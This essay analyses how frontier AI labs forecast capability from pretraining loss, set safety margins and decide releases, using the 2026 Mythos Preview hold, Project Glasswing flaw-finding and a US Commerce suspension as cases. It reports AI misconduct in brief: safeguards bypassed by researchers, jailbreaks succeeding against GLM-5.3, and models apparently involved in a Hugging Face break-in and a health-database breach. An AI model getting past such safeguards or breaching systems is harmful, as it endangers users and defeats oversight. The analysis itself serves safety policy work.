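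A limit on loss has one large advantage over the thresholds in existing safety frameworks, because a lab can forecast loss before training starts but can't test for a dangerous ability until it has a model. The lab would know in advance if a planned model was going to cross the limit, and it could watch the loss during training and stop in time. OpenAI could presumably have forecast Astra's loss long before its tests in August pointed to the Critical level.

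The limit's main weakness is that it covers only pretraining. Pachocki lists this as a caveat, since reasoning in written steps makes a model far more capable without improving its perplexity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks the measure misses "at least half the picture". He reads OpenAI's graph as showing that pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Yet GPT-5, released between the two, scored 24 points higher than GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A common limit just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed all of that progress.

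Mowshowitz also thinks GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar perplexity. GPT-4.5, from February 2025, was much larger than its predecessor, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that many people found it disappointing. An analyst at Epoch AI believed that OpenAI considered it worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. Fourteen months later, GPT-5.5 beat the trend in cyberattacks. If the two models do have about the same perplexity, most of the difference in ability came from what OpenAI did after pretraining.

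The other big problem is that losses are hard to compare between labs, because the loss is an average per token and labs split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 800. If one splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 900, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.89. That gap is larger than the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI itself changed how it splits text between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz relays a concern that the graph may not correct for this. If it doesn't, the flat stretch after GPT-4 could be hiding some progress.

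Measuring the error per character would solve that part of the problem, but labs would still have to choose a shared text. Lourie and colleagues (2025) show that switching the test text from ordinary web text to computer code can reverse which of two training datasets looks better. A shared test text would therefore favour labs that happened to train on similar material, and a lab could deliberately train on such material to change its score. OpenAI's internal code can't serve as the shared text because other labs would have to see it.

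Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is a product of the measurement, and that OpenAI admits its sample of unseen text is small. Pachocki adds that nobody knows the floor, the c in the scaling law. If it were 0.6, a drop from 0.90 to 0.80 would remove a third of the remaining avoidable error, while a drop from 0.70 to 0.65 would remove half. The smaller drop might matter more, so later limits would have to be closer together.

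Pachocki proposed perplexity as an early sign that new abilities are likely, not as a test of accuracy. According to PYMNTS, researchers at Google DeepMind also objected that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate, which is true but doesn't rule out his use of it. Scores within one lab may be enough for that use, because a lab that compares its next model only with its own earlier ones, on the same text, avoids most of the problems of comparison. Mowshowitz asks other labs to publish at least these comparisons.

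### Planning a release with a partial forecast

A lab that expects its next model to have a lower loss than any it has built knows that the model may have abilities it hasn't seen before, but not which ones. It can therefore schedule much of the pre-release work in advance, but not the release itself.

| Stage | What the lab can know | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | The expected loss, and rough scores on tests with a good record of scaling | Protection for the weights, bookings with outside testers, which harder tests to build |
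| During training | The actual loss, and some of the abilities that have already appeared | Whether to continue, and how to restrict early internal use |
| When the model is finished | What testers can get it to do with tools and many attempts, and whether the safeguards work | Who gets access, to which functions and when |
| After release | What users and attackers have discovered | Whether to widen, restrict or withdraw access |

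A lab that promises a release date because its loss forecast looks good can't yet know whether it should keep that promise. If tests then show that the model has crossed a danger threshold, everyone judging the safeguards will be under pressure to meet the date. The lab would do better to set a start date and a minimum length for testing, and to announce the launch once it has the results.

If a lab tests checkpoints and finds a dangerous ability halfway through training, it can work on safeguards during the second half. But a negative result on a checkpoint soon goes out of date. If an ability is equally likely to appear at any point in training, a lab that runs its last checkpoint test after 80 percent of training has a one in five chance of missing it. The lab therefore needs to repeat the dangerous-capability tests on the finished model, including those in which no checkpoint showed the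 ability.

A checkpoint can also lack training that the finished model will have. It may not yet be able to follow instructions well or use tools, and so fail tasks that it already has most of the knowledge for. Testers can partly make up for this by briefly training the checkpoint further before testing it.

Forecasts are least reliable when the lab changes its methods. When a lab uses a scaling law, it assumes that it will train the large model with the same methods as the small ones. Pachocki reports a steep improvement in OpenAI's loss in 2026 and attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in computing. If AI systems begin to find better pretraining methods, as he expects, a curve fitted to last year's models will underestimate the next one. The lab would have to train small models with the new method before it could make a useful forecast.

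### How large a safety margin should be

A lab can allow for these errors by preparing for a more capable model than it expects. This safety margin has to cover both errors in the forecast and any gains in capability after the tests.

A lab testing a checkpoint on the 32-step attack described earlier might find that it succeeds at each step 92 percent of the time. The lab expects the finished model to reach 94 percent, but its past forecasts have been wrong by up to two points, and it thinks better tools could add another two. At 94 percent per step, the model would complete 14 percent of attacks. At 98 percent, the top of the margin, it would complete 52 percent. The lab should build its safeguards for a model that completes 52 percent. If the finished model reaches only 94 percent per step, the lab will have spent money on protection it didn't need yet, but it can use the same protection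 for the next model.

This works because the lab can measure the skill in small steps. It couldn't do the same for an ability on which every earlier model scores zero, because it would have no past forecasts to estimate its error from. Anthropic had a version of this problem when it tried to express its margin as a multiple of computing power, and it dropped the sixfold figure in 2024. That is hardly surprising, since a given increase in computing power changes the loss predictably but didn't change the score as regularly on more than half of the 46 tasks that Lourie, Hu and Cho examined.

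For these abilities, a lab can get its margin from extra time and limited access instead. It can release the new model first to a small group of users it monitors closely, switch off the functions it understands least, and give testers time to look for abilities not on its list, without having to know what those might be. Pachocki's range from 0.68 to 0.70 would be a sensible place to do this even if no other lab agreed to a limit.

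### When a decision goes out of date

Tests measure what people can get out of a model at the time of testing. OpenAI saw that GPT-4 could already reason usefully in written steps, and this led it to develop the training behind its later reasoning models. The experts who tested GPT-4 before its launch did not have that training to try. Their results were a fair guide to what users could do with the model in March 2023, but did little to predict what a developer could build on similar pretraining two years later.

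A model's abilities often change a lot after pretraining. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that techniques such as training a model to follow instructions can shift its scores substantially while the computing power used in pretraining stays the same. Users can make smaller changes without altering the weights the lab approved, by writing better prompts, connecting the model to a program that checks its work, or letting it try more often. If a new tool raises success per step from 94 to 96 percent, the chance of completing the 32-step attack rises from 14 to 27 percent.

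A lab should therefore record in its release decision which tools, how many attempts and what further training its tests covered. When one of these changes a lot, the lab should test again, even if it hasn't trained a new model. If the change is a new tool of its own, it should test before launch, while it still controls the timing. If outsiders build the tool, the lab has to notice it before it can test the model with it.

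A late test is still useful if the lab hosts the model and can restrict it. If the weights are open, the margin at release has to be large enough to cover improvements that nobody has invented yet. A lab that can't justify a margin that large can keep the model on its own servers for a year or so, see how much others improve its abilities, and then decide whether to release the weights.

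## What a delayed release buys and what it costs

A delayed release is valuable if attackers can't get the same skills elsewhere and somebody uses the time to make systems safer. Claude Mythos Preview provides the best evidence on both conditions. Anthropic's staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026, the company announced the restricted model on 7 April, and Fable 5 became available to the public on 9 June.

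The hold lasted 105 days from first internal use, or 63 days from the announcement. The second figure is probably closer to the real delay, because Anthropic would have needed some of the six weeks between first use and the announcement for testing anyway.

### How long the skills stayed scarce

The UK's AI Security Institute estimates that its 32-step network attack would take a person 20 hours. In April, Claude Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

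This lead was short. On 30 April the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished the attack in 2 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than Mythos Preview on the institute's expert-level tasks, with 71.4 percent against 68.6, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the defenders' promised head start was "disappearing faster than expected". In results published in May, GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10 attempts, equalling Mythos Preview's April result.

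By then Anthropic had given the AI Security Institute a newer version of Mythos Preview, which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. The institute reports that this version also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which no model had done before. A lab can keep improving a model while withholding it, so a rival that catches up may have matched only an older version. However, with only ten attempts each, two equally good models would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time.

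GPT-5.5 ended much of Anthropic's commercial lead in this skill, but attackers still couldn't use it without restrictions, because OpenAI could monitor and block its users. Attackers gain more from open-weight models, which they can run without being monitored. The strongest open-weight models in cybersecurity came from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (Z.ai).

| Date in 2026 | Days after 7 April | Event |
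|---|---|---|
| 30 April | 23 | The UK institute reports that GPT-5.5 has finished the network attack |
| 9 June | 63 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public |
| 13 June | 67 | Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.2 |
| 29 September | 175 | Anthropic describes Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, as having capabilities similar to Mythos Preview's |

How far GLM-5.2 trailed depends on the skill tested. SecureWorld's *Alert* cites tests in which GLM-5.2 found software flaws about as well as Mythos. The AI Security Institute, however, found it similar to Opus 4.6, then about four months old, on short cybersecurity tasks, and by another measure similar only to Opus 4.5, then about seven months old. The institute therefore estimated a lag of four to seven months.

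GLM-5.3 narrowed the gap with Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, wrote for Anthropic that comparable models "have now arrived". Anthropic benefits when a competitor's model looks dangerous, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also assessed GLM-5.3 and called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. In early June, Anthropic had warned that competitors might release similar models without safeguards in 6 to 12 months, according to Leodex's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to 150 orgs ahead of IPO filing*. Anthropic later judged that it had taken less than four months.

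### Equal scores, unequal attackers

Two models with the same score may differ in what they let an attacker do. The institute's simulated network has no active defenders, and the test doesn't penalize a model for setting off alarms. A model that breaks in noisily can match a stealthy one there but fail against a bank whose security staff monitor the network overnight.

Testing one skill also reveals little about the others. Commey notes that a substitute model may be able to discover flaws without being able to carry out an intrusion by itself. GLM-5.3, for example, scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, which tests finding known flaws, and beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But on ExploitBench, which tests turning flaws into attacks, it scored 54.4 percent against 78.0 for Mythos 5. In a six-hour test on a similar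 benchmark, it completed 130 tasks against 247, as eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports.

Another open-weight model, Kimi K3, was much further behind. US and UK institutes tested it in July on 41 ExploitBench tasks, and it never ran code of its choosing on the target, the most severe outcome. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20 tasks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

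Price is a weaker barrier. The institute allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at the network attack. At the $25 to $125 per million that partners paid for Mythos Preview, an attempt that used the full allowance would cost between $2,500 and $12,500. Three in ten attempts succeeded, so a completed attack would cost between about $8,000 and $42,000, which a criminal group could afford. Anthropic now charges vetted users of Mythos 5.2 about a third as much per token.

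So skill at finding flaws stayed scarce for perhaps ten weeks, and skill at exploiting them for closer to six months.

### What the partners did with the time

Anthropic and about 50 partners found flaws quickly through Project Glasswing. By 22 May, they had found more than 10,000 that they rated high or critical. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. One Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times the usual number of patches.

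Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. The results of these scans are easier to follow from discovery to repair. The May figures for reports and patches come from the Cloud Security Alliance. The later figures come from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), for which the security company VulnCheck independently checked Anthropic's public records almost five months after the launch.

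| Flaws of all severities | 22 May | Almost five months after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Found, according to the model | 23,019 | 26,153 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 1,596 | About 2,550 |
| Patched | 97 | 202 or 421 |

Garrity couldn't reconcile Anthropic's detailed ledger, which showed 202 patches, with its dashboard, which showed 421. Even if the higher number is right, maintainers patched only about 22 flaws a week over the summer, while the model's reports added about 200 new ones. At 22 patches a week, maintainers would need more than 20 years to clear the list.

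The list overstates the work because some findings are wrong and many are minor. By May, outside firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of the supposedly serious findings. They confirmed about 91 percent as real flaws, but only 62 percent as serious ones. Garrity found a similar problem in the later ledger. The model had rated 91.5 percent of its findings high or critical, but maintainers rated only 51.3 percent that severely.

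Garrity also doubts Anthropic's claim that nine out of ten findings are real, because Anthropic had withdrawn 245 of them and maintainers had fixed only 202. The withdrawn findings are just under a tenth of the flaws Anthropic had reported, which fits its claim if the open reports turn out to be as reliable. The low number of fixes suggests slow repair more than false alarms.

Two stages of human work limit how quickly flaws are fixed. First, somebody has to reproduce each flaw, judge its severity and write a report, and about nine in ten findings had not got past this stage. Then maintainers have to design and release a patch, and some asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they couldn't keep up. In May, many reports were still within the usual 90-day period for fixing a flaw. By late August, that period had ended for all 1,596 flaws Anthropic had reported by 22 May, and even by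 the dashboard's count, the number of patched flaws equalled only about a quarter of that total.

Companies that repaired their own code were much faster. Customers of Anthropic's code-scanning product patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale. An organisation with its own engineers could therefore make good use of a head start. Volunteer projects mostly got a longer list of problems, and another person to sort the reports would have helped them more than another month of exclusive access.

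A long queue is also dangerous because an attacker with a similar model could find the flaws waiting in it. In 18 cases, somebody had patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it. Some of those repairs may have been accidental, but they show that others can discover a flaw while it waits in Anthropic's queue.

### Could weaker models have found the same flaws?

The security expert Bruce Schneier thinks one can learn little about Mythos from Glasswing's success. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, he calls the project a "fantastic PR move" and says it is "just not true" that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. He also objects that Anthropic withheld the details others need to check its results.

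Anthropic partly agrees. It wrote in May that many generally available models could already find large numbers of flaws, although they missed the most sophisticated ones and were worse at exploiting what they found. It withholds details because publishing an unpatched flaw would put users at risk. That is a good reason to keep a particular flaw secret for a few months, but not to refuse an independent comparison of the models on flaws that are already patched.

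Mozilla's tenfold increase is the best evidence in Anthropic's favour, but Mozilla's engineers may have searched longer or used better tools the second time, so it isn't a controlled comparison. The GLM-5.2 results support Schneier on finding flaws, while the ExploitBench results support Anthropic on exploiting them.

If both are right, the restriction looks better than either side suggests. Defenders outside the programme lost less than it seemed, because they could find many of their flaws with models they could already buy. Attackers went without the skill they needed most. Defenders mainly lost the ability to produce working exploits, which quickly prove that a flaw is real and serious. That loss mattered because sorting real flaws from false ones was the bottleneck in their work.

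### Whether the restrictions held

An unauthorised group got into Mythos on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it, according to Tech Trenches, which mentions no damage from the breach. The programme was meant to restrict the model to vetted defenders and failed to do so on its first day, so estimates of the value of a head start should allow for such leaks.

Vetting users also doesn't restrain the model itself, as the Hugging Face break-in in July showed. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) also mentions a report that an OpenAI model had breached a database of Australia's health system. Delaying a public launch would not have prevented either incident.

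Open-weight models had the weakest restrictions. Z.ai first limited GLM-5.3 to selected security partners in mid-August, but by 17 September the US government's centre was assessing it as an open-weight model. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time, depending on the technique, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. A competitor ran these tests, and other testers might get different rates. But even much stronger safeguards would have given only limited protection, since users can train them out of an open-weight model.

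### The cost to users and to the lab

Most of the people who waited for Mythos wanted a better model for writing software, analysing documents or planning a project, not for hacking. Nobody has measured what they lost by waiting, but two later releases give some idea of how much a few weeks can matter. On the Remote Labor Index, a test built from paid freelance projects, Anthropic reports 17.9 percent for Fable 5.1 and 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2, which it released ten weeks later. If the company had held Fable 5.2 back for 63 days, its customers would have spent that time with a model that completed less than half as much of this work.

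Some of these drawbacks remain after launch when a release is staged. OpenAI warned that GPT-6 Astra's safeguards might misclassify legitimate work as misuse and slow, pause or stop it, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A user who has already promised someone a result may be worse off if the task stops halfway than if she had never had the model.

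The delay also had a commercial cost for Anthropic. In October, Dario Amodei answered a critic on X by listing nine decisions that he said had hurt the company's business but made AI safer. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, quotes him on the decision to withhold Mythos-class models from February to June: "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." The GPT-5.5 results suggest that the lead in cybersecurity was closer to weeks. It may have been longer in other skills, and Amodei had a reason to make the sacrifice sound large.

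In its stock-market prospectus, Anthropic also warns that safety measures could reduce its revenue and "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", according to Tech Trenches. Wang and Soni report that Anthropic ties its revenue to new models and considers a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases "inherent to remaining at the frontier". It told investors that the returns on its safety spending were unclear. The company also sees a risk in the pace of releases that it depends on commercially. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the filing acknowledges that new models could arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate and protect them properly.

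These warnings don't include an estimate of the loss. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* gives revenue of $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up 45 percent from the second quarter. That implies about $11.6 billion for the second quarter, when the hold was in force, or $890 million a week. If a public launch in April would have raised revenue by a tenth, the hold cost Anthropic about $89 million a week, or $800 million over the nine weeks. The tenth is a guess. The loss was smaller if Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve many more customers, which is possible given how fast it was growing.

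Investors may not regard a delay as a cost, but the evidence is weak. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on 30 November, when it announced its latest delays, but funds that track the MSCI indexes had to buy the stock that day regardless of the delays.

### How rivals responded

When one lab holds back, its rivals can use the time to win its customers, copy its caution, or both. On 1 September, the day OpenAI announced its limits on Astra's cybersecurity functions, Anthropic released updates to Fable and Mythos that addressed customers' complaints about price, data sharing and unnecessary refusals. Constantin reports that Amodei claims rivals sometimes use Anthropic's strict biology safeguards as a selling point against it.

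Anthropic's current pause in general releases will show how much customers care about delays. Google is one of the companies that could benefit. In the comparison Anthropic published with Fable 5.2, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led on a test of business workflows, 53.9 percent to 51.4, but trailed on most other tests. A firm that mainly wants to automate such workflows already has a reason to consider Google's model, and a long pause would strengthen it.

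Some evidence also suggests that caution spreads between labs. Z.ai's limited launch of GLM-5.3 resembled Anthropic's programme for Mythos. Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, who believes it was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying the release of weights. Z.ai also published a ledger, much like Anthropic's, of 2,436 flaws it had found in open-source projects.

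Amodei calls this kind of influence a "race to the top", in which one careful company at the frontier raises the standard for the rest. Z.ai delayed its release by only a few weeks, and Anthropic considers that release dangerous. The example supports Amodei's theory about what other labs will imitate, but gives little reason to think they will keep delaying releases when doing so hurts their business.

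### A rough balance

A simple calculation shows what the nine-week hold had to achieve to be worth its cost. Suppose that a public release in April would have let attackers do a certain amount of damage each week. The hold prevents that damage for as long as attackers have no equally good model. Afterwards, the patches that defenders made during the hold prevent part of it for a while longer. The hold breaks even when

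weekly damage = (weekly cost × length of hold) / (weeks attackers wait + coverage × share patched × weeks of later protection)

Coverage is the share of the possible damage that would have gone through software in the programme.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the hold | 9 weeks | Measured |
| Weekly cost | $89 million | Guess, based on reported revenue |
| Weeks attackers wait | 9 or 4 | Guess; 4 assumes they could use a model like GPT-5.5 freely soon after it appeared |
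| Coverage | 50 percent | Guess |
| Share patched | 1 or 80 percent | The first is roughly what open-source projects achieved; the second is a guess for companies with their own engineers |
| Weeks of later protection | 26 | Guess at how long the flaws would otherwise have stayed open |

The cost estimate uses Anthropic's lost revenue as a proxy for its customers' total losses, which could be much larger. With these inputs, the hold is worthwhile if attackers would otherwise have done at least as much damage as the estimated cost.

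| Speed of patching | Attackers wait 9 weeks | Attackers wait 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Slow (1 percent) | $88 million a week | $194 million a week |
| Fast (80 percent) | $41 million a week | $56 million a week |

Fast patching makes the hold worthwhile at less than half the damage required when patching is slow. It also makes the result depend much less on rivals, because most of the benefit comes after the hold ends. When patching is slow, the hold provides little benefit beyond the weeks attackers go without the model, and a rival can cut those short at any time. With 80 percent patched but only 10 percent coverage, the break-even point for a nine-week wait rises from $41 million to $72 million, so a programme needs to reach the software that matters as well as fix it.

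The actual damage could be far higher than any of these amounts if there is one large attack, or lower in a quiet year. The calculation also assumes a public release without safeguards. Classifiers that stopped half of the attacks would double every figure in the table, because the hold would then prevent only half as much damage. Once a lab has good classifiers, it has much less reason to keep waiting.

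The lab's own break-even point is higher than society's. Commey writes a private lab's payoff as its profit minus the share of the harm it bears. If Anthropic bore a tenth of the damage through lawsuits, lost customers and a worse reputation, then even with fast patching and a nine-week wait, it would need to expect about $410 million of damage a week for the delay to pay off for its shareholders. If the expected damage were between $41 million and $410 million a week, the public would gain from a delay that would lose the company money.

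## Who decides on a release and who can check the decision

If a delay can help the public while losing a company money, it matters who decides. In the United States, the company normally does. Government testers and outside evaluators can examine part of its reasoning, and several laws require it to publish more. In June 2026, however, the US government forced two models out of use three days after their launch.

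### Inside the labs

Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final judgement on whether a model's safeguards were good enough. Before going ahead, they had to share the decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can appoint most of its directors. This lets them influence releases indirectly, but they don't vote on a launch.

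At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, which management can accept or reject. The Safety and Security Committee, part of the nonprofit foundation that controls the company, can halt a release that management has approved. This is the strongest formal check at any of the three labs, but OpenAI publishes little about how the committee uses it.

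Google DeepMind is a division of a much larger company. Under its early 2025 framework, the plan for a model that approaches a danger threshold goes to one or more councils run by Google's own executives and staff, such as DeepMind's AGI Safety Council or Google's Trust and Compliance Council.

All three labs publish a system card or model card describing a new model's tests, and Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports. These documents describe the model in much more detail than the decision to release it. They rarely mention the original launch date, the alternatives that management considered or the employees who objected. They can also appear too late for anyone to use them to argue against a launch. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to users in March 2025 and published the model card about three weeks later.

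Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 gave its directors new investors to answer to. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose, which makes a costly delay easier to defend. Under Delaware law, only investors with at least 2 percent of the shares can sue over how directors strike that balance, but in a listed company a holding of $2 million is enough. For a company worth $500 billion, listing lowers the required stake from $10 billion to $2 million. A shareholder could sue on the grounds that Anthropic released a model too early or too late. Courts usually defer to directors on such questions, so I expect the share price to affect releases more than lawsuits do.

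### Testers without a veto

Government institutes and private firms test many frontier models before release, usually by agreement with the developer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) lists the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and outside firms among the testers who attacked Fable 5's safeguards before launch. A tester that found a universal jailbreak could have warned Anthropic, but the agreement gave it no general power to stop the release.

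Testers who receive only a model also learn little about how the lab uses it. Embedded evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, so they can follow training plans, internal discussions and the use of unreleased models. They might notice that researchers were using a new model before the safety team had finished checking it, which they could not learn by testing the model. Amodei made embedded evaluators the first step of his plan for slowing frontier AI development, and Anthropic has begun working with them.

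METR staff working at Anthropic could compare a private report with the public one, but they couldn't publish most of their best evidence. Under a voluntary arrangement, the lab also chooses the evaluator and can end its access. A modest improvement would be to guarantee evaluators the right to say publicly that they disagree with a release, even if they can't publish their reasons. The company could still release the model, but it couldn't present an evaluator's silence as approval.

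### Laws that ask for reports

The European Union and several US states have binding rules for frontier models, but only the EU's rules treat a large capability gain differently from a small one.

| Rule | Models covered | Effect of a large gain | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | General-purpose models with systemic risk, normally those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Can rule out a lighter procedure | Mostly outside the rules if the lab never puts the model on the market |
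| California's SB 53 | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | None | Large developers must address it in their framework and report on it to the state |
| New York's RAISE Act | Largely follows California | None | Largely follows California |

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. Under the code, a developer assesses a model's risks before putting it on the European market and sends a report to the EU's AI Office. The developer normally has to bring in independent evaluators too, but can skip them if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one that went through the full process.

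To avoid the full assessment, a new model can't score meaningfully higher than the earlier one on relevant quick tests, and the developer must have no reason to expect materially greater risk. A minor update can meet these conditions, but a model with a large jump over its predecessor probably can't. The code therefore requires more evidence for a larger gain, but doesn't impose a delay. This is sensible, although the developer makes the first judgement about whether the models are similar. The European Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, but it doesn't approve each one in advance.

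SB 53 lets developers decide when to release a model. They must publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, however much better it is than the last. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, and these employees may be the only people who know that a company overrode a safety objection to meet a launch date.

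California goes further than the EU on internal use. Large developers must explain how they manage catastrophic risk from their own use of frontier models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also send summaries of their risk assessments to the state, normally every three months. But developers write their own risk frameworks, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate.

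New York came closer to regulating the release itself. The legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that prohibited developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments removed the prohibition and brought the law close to California's. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

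In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei groups Illinois's SB 315 with the California and New York laws as transparency legislation that Anthropic helped pass. He thinks transparency was the right aim while the dangers were uncertain, because a law written too early might have required useless work and missed the real risks. After Mythos Preview, he thinks transparency is not enough.

### The June suspension

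Until the summer of 2026, the federal government relied on persuasion. In the spring, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give another 70 organisations access to Mythos Preview. According to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, the White House was worried about national security and about whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both existing users and the government. Then, within a month, the government created a voluntary process for reviewing models and used a compulsory power that was not part of that process.

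| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order on voluntary pre-release reviews |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes a licence requirement, and Anthropic disables both models |
| 23 June | A customer challenges the requirement in court |
| 26 June | Commerce allows approved US organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 |
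| 30 June | Commerce lifts the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returns the next day |

The executive order of 2 June disclaimed any authority to create licensing, preclearance or permit requirements for AI models, as Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) explains. Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter demanding a licence before any foreign national used Fable 5 or Mythos 5. He threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

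The restriction applied to foreign nationals everywhere, including those who worked for Anthropic in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone, including the American defenders it had created Mythos 5 for. Anthropic could keep selling its other models.

Lutnick relied on export control law. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds. The first is 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b), which lets Commerce tell a particular company that it needs a licence because its product might reach a foreign military-intelligence user. The department calls this notice an "is informed" letter, and it takes effect at once.

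Both grounds were open to challenge. The military-intelligence rule covers particular countries, such as China and Russia, but Lutnick restricted foreign nationals from every country. Commerce also treated sending questions to a model over the internet as receiving an export. But in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. A bill before Congress would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters didn't think Commerce already had that power.

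Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a possible defence of Commerce's position: access to a hosted model might amount to handing over the technology, because a foreign lab can train its own model on the answers. But the export rules on releases to foreign nationals inside the United States exclude the finished version of a computer program, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The essay concludes that the legal backing for Commerce's position was "novel and uncertain". The legal site Lawfare was somewhat more favourable, describing "at least a facially plausible legal framework". Commerce lifted the controls a week after the customer sued.

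### Why the government acted

The letter didn't explain the danger in any detail. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack.

Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the attack code. The company had an obvious interest in minimising the report, but four members of Congress, two from each party, also wanted to know whether other available models had the same ability. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), they asked Lutnick to provide his evidence and to say whether he had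 followed the required interagency and public notice process and what Anthropic would have to do to regain access for its users.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, gave a partial answer at a House hearing in July. He said the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). He said such evaluations come from the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models. No interagency review had taken place, and he said this kind of letter didn't need one.

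Bypassing a model's classifiers matters more when the model is stronger. A complete failure of Fable's classifiers would have given the public something close to Mythos 5. That risk could justify an urgent investigation even if the first bypass revealed nothing new. It is a weaker reason to switch off the model for everyone before finding out how far the bypass went.

Some observers suspected a political motive, according to NDTV's *US Lifts Export Ban On Anthropic's Fable 5*. In February, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without limits on surveillance and weapons, and Trump had ordered agencies to stop using its products. But the government also asked OpenAI, with which it was on better terms, to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners before its launch. That makes hostility to Anthropic a less complete explanation, although Anthropic was treated differently in that it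 received an order after a launch. OpenAI complied but said such reviews were not sustainable, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

To restore access to Fable 5, Anthropic trained another classifier. It blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but also interrupted more harmless programming work. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the suspension improved safety only slightly while making the model unavailable for nearly three weeks.

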